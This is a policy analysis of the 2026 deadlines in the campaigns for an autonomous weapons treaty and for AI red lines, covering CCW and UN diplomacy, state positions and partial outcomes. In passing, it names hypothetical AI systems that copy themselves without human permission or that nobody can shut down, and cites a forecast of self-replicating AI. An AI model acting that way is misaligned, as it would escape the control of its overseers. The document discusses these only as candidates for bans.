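# Deadlines and Partial Outcomes in the Campaigns for an Autonomous Weapons Treaty and for AI Red Lines

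## What was asked for by 2026, and of whom

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and headline writers call them killer robots. The definition depends on what the weapon does, whatever its shape and whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. It excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target from a distant screen, but includes a warship's anti-missile system that fires on whatever its sensors take for an incoming missile. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that some armed forces already use such systems. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains the worry that the weapon's operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

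An AI red line is a specific ban on an AI use or behaviour that its advocates consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. A ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons would be a red line on use, and a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission would be a red line on behaviour. Weapons that kill without human control are also a common candidate, so red lines overlap with the proposed autonomous weapons treaty, though different people have pursued the two in different places.

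Both campaigns set deadlines in 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that watches over the laws of war, asked states for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society initiative, asked governments for an agreement by the end of that year. None of them could deliver what they asked for, because only states make treaties, and the Secretary-General has no means of holding a government to a deadline.

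### Two forums with different rules

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Anyone who uses them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient and oppose new binding rules.

States have debated autonomous weapons longest in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its main text contains general clauses and procedure, while the bans and limits are in attached protocols, five so far, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. Those who want an autonomous weapons treaty inside the CCW therefore want a sixth protocol, which would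 bind only the parties that accepted it.

The CCW's parties take decisions at a yearly meeting and, every five years, at a review conference. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all parties. The Group can draft texts and make recommendations, but it cannot adopt a protocol or give itself a mandate to negotiate one. Only the parties can take either step, and by CCW practice they decide only when no state objects. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the most notable of the states that have repeatedly used this rule to block proposals for a binding instrument.

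In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states have a vote and a majority decides. Its First Committee handles disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In the CCW, Russia's objection alone would have blocked the text. The resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, attended by officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen that had never joined the CCW. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution that the ICRC treats as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to A News.

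Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations. But the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty under majority rules. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### The weapons target: "conclude" becomes "begin"

In July 2023, in his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres recommended that member states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all other types. The prohibition can be read narrowly, as covering only weapons that meet both conditions. On that reading, the treaty would ban only weapons whose use existing law already forbids.

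Guterres and Spoljaric made a more specific request that October. In ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked world leaders to "launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument" and conclude them by 2026. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. They called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line. For all other autonomous weapons, they asked for human supervision, a way to switch the weapon off, and limits on where, when and for how long the weapons are used, the types of target and the scale of force. The ICRC now calls this division into banned and restricted weapons the "two-tier" approach. They argued for new law because, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply.

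The appeal asked states to "launch" negotiations and to "conclude" them by 2026. Human Rights Watch read it that way at the time, in *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots*, and welcomed a "timeframe for completing negotiations". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, emphasized the launch instead. The headline of its *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023) calls on states to launch negotiations "as soon as possible" and does not mention 2026. The date is also ambiguous. Read strictly, "by 2026" means before that year begins, but delegates who echoed the appeal two years later spoke of the end of 2026, as recorded in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

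The CCW parties responded within weeks. In November 2023 they told the Group of Governmental Experts to work by consensus for ten days a year, to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", and to report to the 2026 review conference. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this schedule took up all the time the appeal had allowed without starting treaty negotiations.

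Guterres kept the strong wording for some time, repeating the call to conclude a treaty by 2026 in a report of August 2024, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted, and in a message to the New York consultations of May 2025. The ICRC changed its wording sooner. In a paper for the CCW parties, ICRC (2025) urged them to "commence such negotiations" as soon as possible in 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal in August 2026, in a text that the ICRC published. They wrote that "negotiations must begin now" and pointed to the November review conference as the clearest path available, but they gave no date for finishing and dropped the passage on machine learning.

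Press reports of that conference disagreed about what the target had been. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times, in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that Guterres had set a 2026 deadline "for launching negotiations". In A News's report of the closing night, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, recalled that Guterres had wanted an instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of the year. Nakamitsu's account fits the 2023 appeal, while the Associated Press may have had the 2026 appeal in mind.

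The 2023 wording set a target to "conclude", which would be met once negotiators adopted a treaty text, even if no state had yet ratified it. By the summer of 2026 this was clearly not going to happen, because no treaty negotiation had started. The 2026 wording set a target to "launch", which a single decision by one conference could meet. The conference could still make that decision, which is presumably why the ICRC had moved to this wording. But whether the new target was met depends on how the decision was worded. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations in Geneva refused to have "negotiate" in the mandate, and the parties settled for a softer word. The conference president was still able to announce that they had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". It is debatable whether this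 meets the 2026 target, but it does not meet the 2023 one.

### The AI target: one deadline, three versions

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the AI campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025, as the General Assembly met for its 80th session. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and asks that the red lines be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

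More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the list has since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. It includes 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some signatories work at the companies that red lines would constrain, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow, a scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. No state has signed, whereas more than 120 countries supported talks on an autonomous weapons treaty by May 2025.

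The Global Call also differs from the weapons appeals in leaving open what an agreement should prohibit. The organisers give examples, from nuclear command to systems that nobody can shut down, but the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. An agreement on any one red line might therefore meet the call's demand, and so might an agreement among a handful of governments, since the call sets no minimum number.

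The call sets a very high bar for the quality of the agreement, however. The organisers say that any treaty should have clear prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body, and they suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the inspectors. Few arms treaties have all of that. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as proof that rivals can agree, has no verification body. The demand for "operational" red lines also raises a technical difficulty on top of the diplomatic one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by civil-society supporters on the OECD's AI site, argues that a red line works only if testers can tell whether a system will cross it. It may be possible to define self-replication that precisely, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define. Asked whether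 developers of today's language models could prove that their systems will stay within a given line, the supporters answer "probably they cannot".

The same post nevertheless describes the Global Call as seeking an "international political agreement". A political agreement usually means commitments without legal force, so a joint statement by ministers, without inspectors or penalties, would satisfy this wording. Governments had come close to that before the campaign began, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to identifying risk thresholds that advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation.

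The organisers' answers to frequent questions give a third version. For the end of 2026 they propose either that a General Assembly resolution "could be initiated" to welcome red lines and invite negotiations, or that a group of willing states launch treaty negotiations through a ministerial statement. In this version the deadline is for starting a process, and in the case of the resolution perhaps only for tabling a draft. Campaigns often, and legitimately, pair a large public demand with a smaller working plan. But the organisers warn that these answers may not capture every signatory's view. The 300 people signed the demanding sentence, which includes enforcement, and anyone claiming success because of a resolution inviting talks would have to reconcile that claim with what they signed.

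### What each kind of result obliges a state to do

Several outcomes are possible between a refusal to talk and a treaty with inspectors, and the disputes in both campaigns are largely about which of them to accept.

| Result | What it obliges a state to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Nothing in law; other states can hold its conduct up against them | The eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW parties endorsed in 2019 |
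| Political declaration | Nothing in law; the state publicly promises to act in a certain way | The Seoul ministerial statement of 2024 |
| Negotiating mandate | To let a named body negotiate, on the terms that the mandate fixes; no duty to accept the outcome | What the ICRC asked of the CCW review conference in 2026 |
| Framework convention | Once it has ratified, to keep the general duties and follow the procedures | The CCW itself; the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since 2024 |
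| Protocol | Once it has accepted the protocol, to obey the specific ban or limit | The CCW protocol on blinding lasers |

The table orders results by how close they are to binding law, which is a poor guide to how much they restrain anyone in the meantime. A mandate comes after a declaration in the table, yet it contains no rule about weapons, and a state may vote for one and go on building what it likes. A declaration with a clear promise at least gives critics something to quote. A framework convention can also be nearly empty. Without its protocols, the CCW would ban no weapon. Draft texts, such as the "rolling text" that the chair of the GGE has revised since 2024, oblige nobody until states adopt them, though they can save years of work in a later negotiation.

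The weapons appeals asked for the instruments at the bottom of the table, either a protocol or a separate treaty of equal force. Depending on the version, the Global Call asked for anything from a resolution inviting talks to a treaty stronger than most existing treaties.

As of early December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, only a two-year mandate, dated 21 November, to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal nature the CCW parties left open. No intergovernmental agreement on AI red lines is known either. The closest things to one are requests. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral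 framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

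## Three views of what a campaign should accept

The offer of a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument forced campaigners to judge whether a result short of a treaty was worth having, a question they and their governments had argued about for years. Some hold out for a binding treaty by a fixed date. Others would agree on terms and non-binding commitments first, and on law later. A few military powers oppose any new binding rules but will accept more talks and voluntary guidelines. Because the CCW works by consensus, these powers limit what anyone else can get there.

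Speakers from all three camps addressed a committee of CCW parties in Geneva in September 2026, as it prepared for the November review conference. The GGE had finished its work the previous Friday by adopting, by consensus, a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument". The committee's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, gives the delegates' reasons at some length, but it comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

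### A treaty by a fixed date

The ICRC's advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) grants that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons, but objects that this law "does not provide all the answers". Its main worry is the difficulty of predicting what such a weapon will strike, especially when AI may respond differently to the same situation. Yet the duty to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians requires somebody to estimate the harm beforehand. Limits on targets, area and duration would make the estimate easier. The ICRC adds that industry also has a reason to want rules, because developers who know the limits early avoid costly redesigns.

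The ICRC's case for haste rests on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before such lasers came into wide use. The comparison gets weaker every year. The ICRC writes that autonomous weapons are already in use and "spreading fast", so a treaty would now have to restrict weapons that armies own, which by the ICRC's own argument is much harder. Supporters of a deadline see this as the reason to set one.

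Campaigners also distrust open-ended talks, because a state that wants no rules loses nothing by continuing them. In November 2019, when the CCW parties met to endorse the eleven guiding principles, the campaign against killer robots called commitments to discuss further principles "a form of diplomatic treading water", in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2019) published. Four years later, Stop Killer Robots objected to the GGE's new mandate for the same reason, after Russia delayed the meeting by more than a day by blocking the rules of procedure.

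By September 2026 many governments had come to share this view of the talks. Austria told the committee that another "deliberative mandate" would settle none of the points the GGE had left open. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also opposed simply renewing the old mandate. The ICRC's representative declared that mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The open points included bans on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons. The representative said states should settle these points in negotiations and not use them as a reason to delay negotiations further.

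*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' briefing for diplomats, concludes that "nothing less" than a move to negotiating a treaty is acceptable in 2026, and that one year of negotiation is enough. It counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, and more than 70 that would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. In October the coalition went further, urging states to turn down any mandate that left the outcome open or did not aim at a protocol, and calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By that standard, the parties should have refused the mandate they adopted on 21 November.

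Besides speeding up the talks, the date serves as a test. Stop Killer Robots (2024) reminded the CCW parties that they had set themselves a deadline "to demonstrate that meaningful progress is achievable within this forum". A deadline can expose the states that block agreement when time runs out, but only if somebody records who they are, because a few delegations in a consensus body can reject wording behind closed doors. The clearest list of opponents in 2026 came from a vote in New York on 29 October, when the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the First Committee resolution that asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Nine countries abstained.

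The organisers of the red-lines campaign make a similar argument, based on how fast the technology is advancing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that waiting could leave less room "both technically and politically" for governments to intervene. The organisers note that in 2025 leading companies already rated the biological misuse risk of their newest models as medium or high. They also cite a forecast that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the median estimate. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. This argument shows at most that states share an interest in the outcome. A government may want everyone to respect a red line and still doubt that its rivals will, and the call's demand for verification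 addresses that doubt.

Supporters of the treaty disagree about where to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots considers the forum less important than starting negotiations, and recommends a little-used route within the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can send a proposal for a new protocol to the Secretary-General, who asks all parties for their views. If a majority agree (at least 65 of the 128), he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW. In August 2026 the coalition counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, one more than needed. But a government willing to negotiate by consensus may not be willing to call a conference over American and Russian objections. At the September committee, Panama suggested exploring Article 8, while Brazil and Colombia wanted negotiations but preferred the CCW's usual process.

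South Africa also wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the subject outside the CCW would deepen divisions and leave out states with different "security interests" and capabilities. Human Rights Watch favours the General Assembly because more countries can take part and delegates can discuss human rights and policing, whereas discussions in the CCW are limited to military and legal questions. Campaigners also have their own interest in the choice of forum, because their right to speak in the CCW is disputed. According to the United Nations transcript of the September committee's opening session, Russia's delegate argued that CCW rules give non-governmental organisations no automatic right to speak, and accepted their presence on condition that they accuse no state of anything.

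### Agreement in stages

Singapore's delegate made the most direct case for patience in September. The delegate said that many people regard a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would not be. If the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out, "it would then hardly be considered effective". A treaty restrains only the states that join it, so one made up of countries that neither build nor buy autonomous weapons would change little on a battlefield. On this view, negotiators have to work by consensus to keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel involved. South Korea likewise spoke of bringing "all major states into the process", and Japan of working toward "rules that can command consensus".

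The gradualists also think that states must agree on terms before they can agree on law. France listed what the experts still had to work out: how to review the legality of a modified weapon, how far a system may alter the parameters of its own mission, what tests it must pass, and how accountability works in practice. A treaty that skipped these points would leave gaps or use words that each party could interpret as it pleased. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, said that working on a common draft had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions. Among other things, they had agreed on a characterisation of the weapons after years of failing to do so. He called the outcome "monumental" and stressed that it was part of a process.

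SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, partly supports this view. It found that states share some common ground on autonomous weapons, but that turning it into results "will require more political will and leadership". If political will is missing, further technical discussion may not create it. SIPRI also thought that states might be missing a chance to connect these talks with the wider debate on military AI, where governments have so far produced non-binding texts. Treaty campaigners are suspicious of that debate. Before the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected from the meeting "aren't enough".

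Gradualists have another reason to dislike a fixed date. If a conference that needs consensus promises a treaty by a certain day, one government can make it miss the deadline, and that public failure may be held against the treaty itself. Belgium made a similar point in October 2026, when it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW, as Løvold reported. Belgium was pressing the parties to agree, but someone who doubts that they will could take the same warning as a reason never to set a deadline.

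UN officials only partly belong to this camp. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agrees with the gradualists on the forum but with the treaty camp on what should happen there. Her message to the September committee made the gradualist point that the strength of the CCW had "always rested on the willingness of states to engage constructively", but it also urged the parties to decide on negotiations for a binding instrument.

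In AI policy, the same person often takes both approaches. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, signed the Global Call, which demands enforcement. In February 2026, governments at the AI summit in New Delhi issued a much weaker declaration, whose commitments were not binding. Russell said they were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding ones on top of them, according to AFP's report in Free Malaysia Today.

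The campaign's organisers planned in much the same way. They proposed that a coalition of willing countries should take red lines to the G7, G20 and BRICS, and that governments should endorse some initial lines at the Delhi summit. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would describe which lines are technically clear and verifiable, and the UN's dialogue on AI governance would hold a consultation and summarise the lines in July 2026. States would invite or launch treaty talks only after that. Each stage was meant to prepare for the next, so missing one matters more to the plan than the public demand suggests.

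Gradualism's weak point is that it has no rule for when preparation should end. Ireland noted that the discussions had lasted for more than ten years, and there will always be another technical question because the technology keeps changing. Progress can also be reversed. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Ireland and Brazil regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. A gradualist can reply that the United States and Russia consented to the remaining text but not to the longer draft.

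Gradualists also disagree about the next stage. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work toward any mandate that had consensus. Singapore mentioned the option of a new mandate for more detailed legal and technical work. Peru wanted a mandate "bold enough" for real progress and balanced enough for broad support, but did not say where that balance lay. Norway and Switzerland stand between the camps. Both wanted to negotiate a binding instrument and would accept political commitments or practical guidelines alongside it. Norway argued that a mandate should leave room for such measures, whereas Stop Killer Robots wanted the mandate to name a protocol and no lesser outcome.

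### No new binding rules

Russia, the United States, India and Israel disagree with the treaty camp over whether existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia told the September committee that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. A Pentagon spokesperson had put it more mildly in May 2025: "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient" (Reuters, published by Cyprus Mail as *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags*, 2025).

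Russia also accepts that humans must control these weapons, but would leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. Treaty supporters want to prevent this. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", under which every army could call its own practice lawful. A government that expects to fight with these weapons has reason to keep its freedom of interpretation, because a limit written for today's systems might rule out better systems later. India said that any future framework must not impede legitimate research and development, and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

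Opponents of new rules add that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. Russia claims that such weapons can bring great advantages under humanitarian law, and the Pentagon spokesperson said they might pose less risk to civilians than conventional weapons. The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, but that recent wars fought with the most sophisticated technology have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Neither side has settled the matter, because the American claim is about what might happen and the ICRC's evidence covers modern warfare in general, without isolating the effect of autonomy.

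Common Dreams (2017) relayed an Associated Press report that the United States considered it "premature" to define autonomous weapons. Nine years later the GGE agreed on a characterisation, and the US delegate praised it at the September committee as something that had "long eluded us". The delegate then said the experts needed more time on other matters, including how existing law applies in detail and when states should review modified systems. Treaty supporters can see in this a pattern where each reason for delay, once answered, is replaced by another. But the outcome also supports the gradualists, since the United States accepted a common description once the experts found one it considered neither too broad nor too narrow.

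Another argument against limits is that law-abiding states would give up useful weapons while others cheated. None of the four governments said this outright when the September committee discussed autonomous weapons. India came closest, observing that states "inhabit different security realities". In another setting, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the First Committee, called persistent non-compliance with arms control agreements by certain states "unacceptable". It did not conclude that new agreements are pointless, and it asked members to hold violators to account. The worry about cheating is serious for autonomous weapons, because a drone that needs a pilot and one that does not may look alike from outside. But it is a stronger argument against a treaty without verification than against treaties in general.

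These governments differ in how much they will do without new law. In September the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, specialised subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they carry out their legal obligations. India also favoured sharing national practice. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Israel emphasised that the agreed elements did not prejudge the nature of any result. All four want to keep the subject in the CCW, where each can block agreement. Russia has been the most openly hostile to work elsewhere. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explained Russia's vote against that year's General Assembly resolution and said that the text pursued "an unacceptable goal".

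China's position is harder to classify. In the Cyprus Mail story, Amnesty International listed China among the states that prefer national guidelines or existing law. In September, China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate that all could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

The US government rejects global governance of AI in general, not just a treaty. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation to Delhi, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He had used almost the same words at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A month later, the US statement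 to the First Committee called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

Kratsios argued in Delhi that rules made in the name of safety would favour the companies that already dominate, shut developing countries out of the AI economy and increase the risk of AI being used for "tyrannical control". He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks could have brought abundance, but fear held it back for decades. He said international efforts tend to be "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", which leaves little room for any agreement, weak or strong. He also doubts the premise of the red-lines campaign. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that at the Security Council he described existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

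He told the summit that safeguards are necessary if the public is to trust AI, and that governments should write them at home, sector by sector. The red-lines organisers reply that companies can avoid one country's rules by moving to a laxer country. They also say the worst harms would cross borders, so a country with good domestic rules could still be harmed if its neighbour lacks them. Someone who considers such harms speculative will find neither point pressing, so the disagreement about global governance is largely about the size of the risk.

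American practice has been less absolute than the slogan. The United States signed the Delhi declaration, as did the rest of the G7 and China, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, though it had refused to sign the statement of the previous summit in Paris. The declaration relied on voluntary measures led by industry. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the breadth of support, and America's in particular, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The red-lines organisers note that Washington and Beijing had already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in 2026. The stated American objection is to international bodies with central authority, which leaves room for voluntary statements and understandings between two governments.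 A campaign that would accept those has more to discuss with Washington than one that insists on inspectors.

### Four questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on matters that the record can help to settle.

Views differ on what the weapons talks achieved. In den Bosch calls the agreed elements monumental. Austria says they fall well below its expectations but are still "no minor feat", while Russia and the United States welcome a text that gives them no new obligations. The gradualists have a case if the talks changed what governments accept, but if the agreed text restates existing law, the treaty camp is right that ten years achieved little.

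Stop Killer Robots thinks one year of negotiation is enough, while the United States asks for several years just to formulate a result. The GGE reached consensus on the final day of its last session by deleting paragraphs that many governments had wanted. A deadline may therefore help states reach agreement but reduce what they agree on.

*Do partial outcomes lead to law?* Russell wants governments to build binding commitments on voluntary ones. Campaigners in 2019 thought that governments would keep producing principles to avoid negotiating. Each may be right in some cases, so it matters under what conditions declarations have led to treaties and under what conditions they have replaced them.

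*Is an agreement without the major powers worth having?* Singapore doubts it. Stop Killer Robots says if some states refuse, those that still value international law must go ahead without them. The red-lines organisers cite the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons, which coalitions of middle powers and civil society created even though the largest military powers refused to join. For AI, the answer depends partly on whether such a coalition controls anything the leading developers need, such as markets, chips or data centres.

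## What the 2019 guiding principles and the rolling text achieved

Campaigners and gradualists judge the weapons talks mainly by two texts. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, and from 2024 to September 2026 the GGE worked through successive versions of its chair's rolling text until it agreed on a set of "elements of an instrument". Neither text is binding, but each needed the consent of Russia, the United States, India and Israel, so comparing them shows how far the governments most opposed to new rules moved in seven years.

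### The eleven principles

In August 2018 the GGE, chaired by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, listed ten "possible guiding principles" in its report. A year later the group added one on human-machine interaction, and in November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed all eleven and annexed them to their report. The endorsement was "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no government gave up a position by agreeing.

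The first guiding principle is that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons, including the potential development and use of autonomous ones. This ruled out the argument that a machine's decision falls outside the laws of war, though hardly anyone was making it. It left open whether the existing rules are enough, so both sides of that dispute could endorse it. Another principle is that states should consider how the new technology might help them comply with the law, which reflects the American argument that it could spare civilians.

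Three principles concern the role of humans. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use the weapon, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States must ensure accountability, among other things by keeping the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. And "human-machine interaction", a subject the group added in 2019, should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that she could not stop after launch.

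The word "interaction" let the group avoid choosing between "meaningful human control", which many governments and most campaigners wanted, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which American policy has called for since 2012. Under the principle, interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context. An army could therefore argue that an engineer who set the target profile months before the battle had provided all the interaction the law requires.

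The parties borrowed the principle on weapons reviews from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states that joined the protocol to check, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. The principle repeats this duty but opens with the words "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". The qualifier matters because the United States, India and Israel never joined the protocol. States usually keep their reviews secret, and the parties did not ask them to publish anything or follow a common method. Under a related principle, risks should be assessed during design, testing and deployment.

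Under other principles, states that develop or buy these weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data, the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Policymakers should avoid describing the weapons as if they were people, which supports the principle that humans stay responsible.

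The last principle describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject. The word "an" does not rule out other forums, but governments that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva could still cite the principle.

The parties had not defined the weapons, prohibited any of them, or set a minimum degree of human control, all of which any treaty would need. Without a definition, a government could endorse every principle and deny that it had such weapons.

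### Two years of commentary and a failed conference

In 2020 the GGE's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, invited governments to comment on how they understood the principles and applied them at home. Austria, Brazil, Germany and several others wrote a joint commentary on the four principles about law, responsibility, interaction and accountability. Kārkliņš then wrote a paper on what the comments had in common. Governments learned more about each other's practice, but the exercise created no duty to report and no regular review. In September 2026 India was still asking for a forum where states could discuss how they apply the principles nationally, according to the United Nations transcript of the review conference's preparatory committee.

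The GGE spent 2021 trying to agree on recommendations for that December's review conference, the first since the parties had endorsed the principles, but delegations' positions had not come much closer. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the proposals they discussed in these years, all of which were compatible with the principles: a binding instrument under the CCW, a non-binding one, a clarification of existing duties, and no further legal measures.

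The GGE reached no agreement on substance in 2021. Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story, reported that the ICRC and several non-governmental organisations had pressed for treaty negotiations, but the parties at the review conference agreed only to continue talks. Reuters' sources named Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. The talks had seemed more urgent since that March, when UN investigators reported that autonomous drones might already have attacked people in Libya. Felix Baumann, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, warned that technology could advance faster than the talks. Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as Austria and New Zealand to start negotiating outside the UN. Five years later they had not done so, and both were still asking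 the CCW for a mandate.

After two years, agreement on general principles had not made it any easier to agree on the next step. The GGE made more progress in May 2023, when its members agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that "control" over autonomous weapons is needed to uphold that law. They also listed ways to exercise control, such as limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Much of the later rolling text elaborates on the 2023 report.

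### The mandate to write "elements of an instrument"

In November 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and other possible measures, "without prejudging its nature". Because an instrument could be a treaty, a protocol or a set of guidelines, treaty supporters could treat the work as effectively drafting a treaty, while the United States and Russia could take part without conceding that one would follow. Norway later stressed that the parties had asked for elements "of an instrument specifically", and argued that the logical next step was to negotiate one. Israel reached the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that the outcome did not prejudge anything.

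The GGE did not finish by 2025, the preferred date. According to UNODA, that year's meeting of the parties gave it ten more days, split between March and the week of 31 August to 4 September 2026. In all, the group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, plus informal consultations.

In den Bosch, as chair, organised the work around a single draft, which he introduced in the second session of 2024. He divided it into "boxes", one for each group of elements, and revised them as delegations responded. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the feminist disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, includes a version dated 26 November 2024, new versions of three boxes from the March 2025 session, and a full update from that May. In September 2025 the first box, on how to characterise autonomous weapons, changed twice in two days. At the end of that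 week, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegates were discussing new ICRC wording on a weapon's critical functions, meaning how it selects and attacks targets. By then 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

### The text of December 2025

The five-part *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, shows how much the governments had provisionally accepted before the final year. It opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could still reopen any clause.

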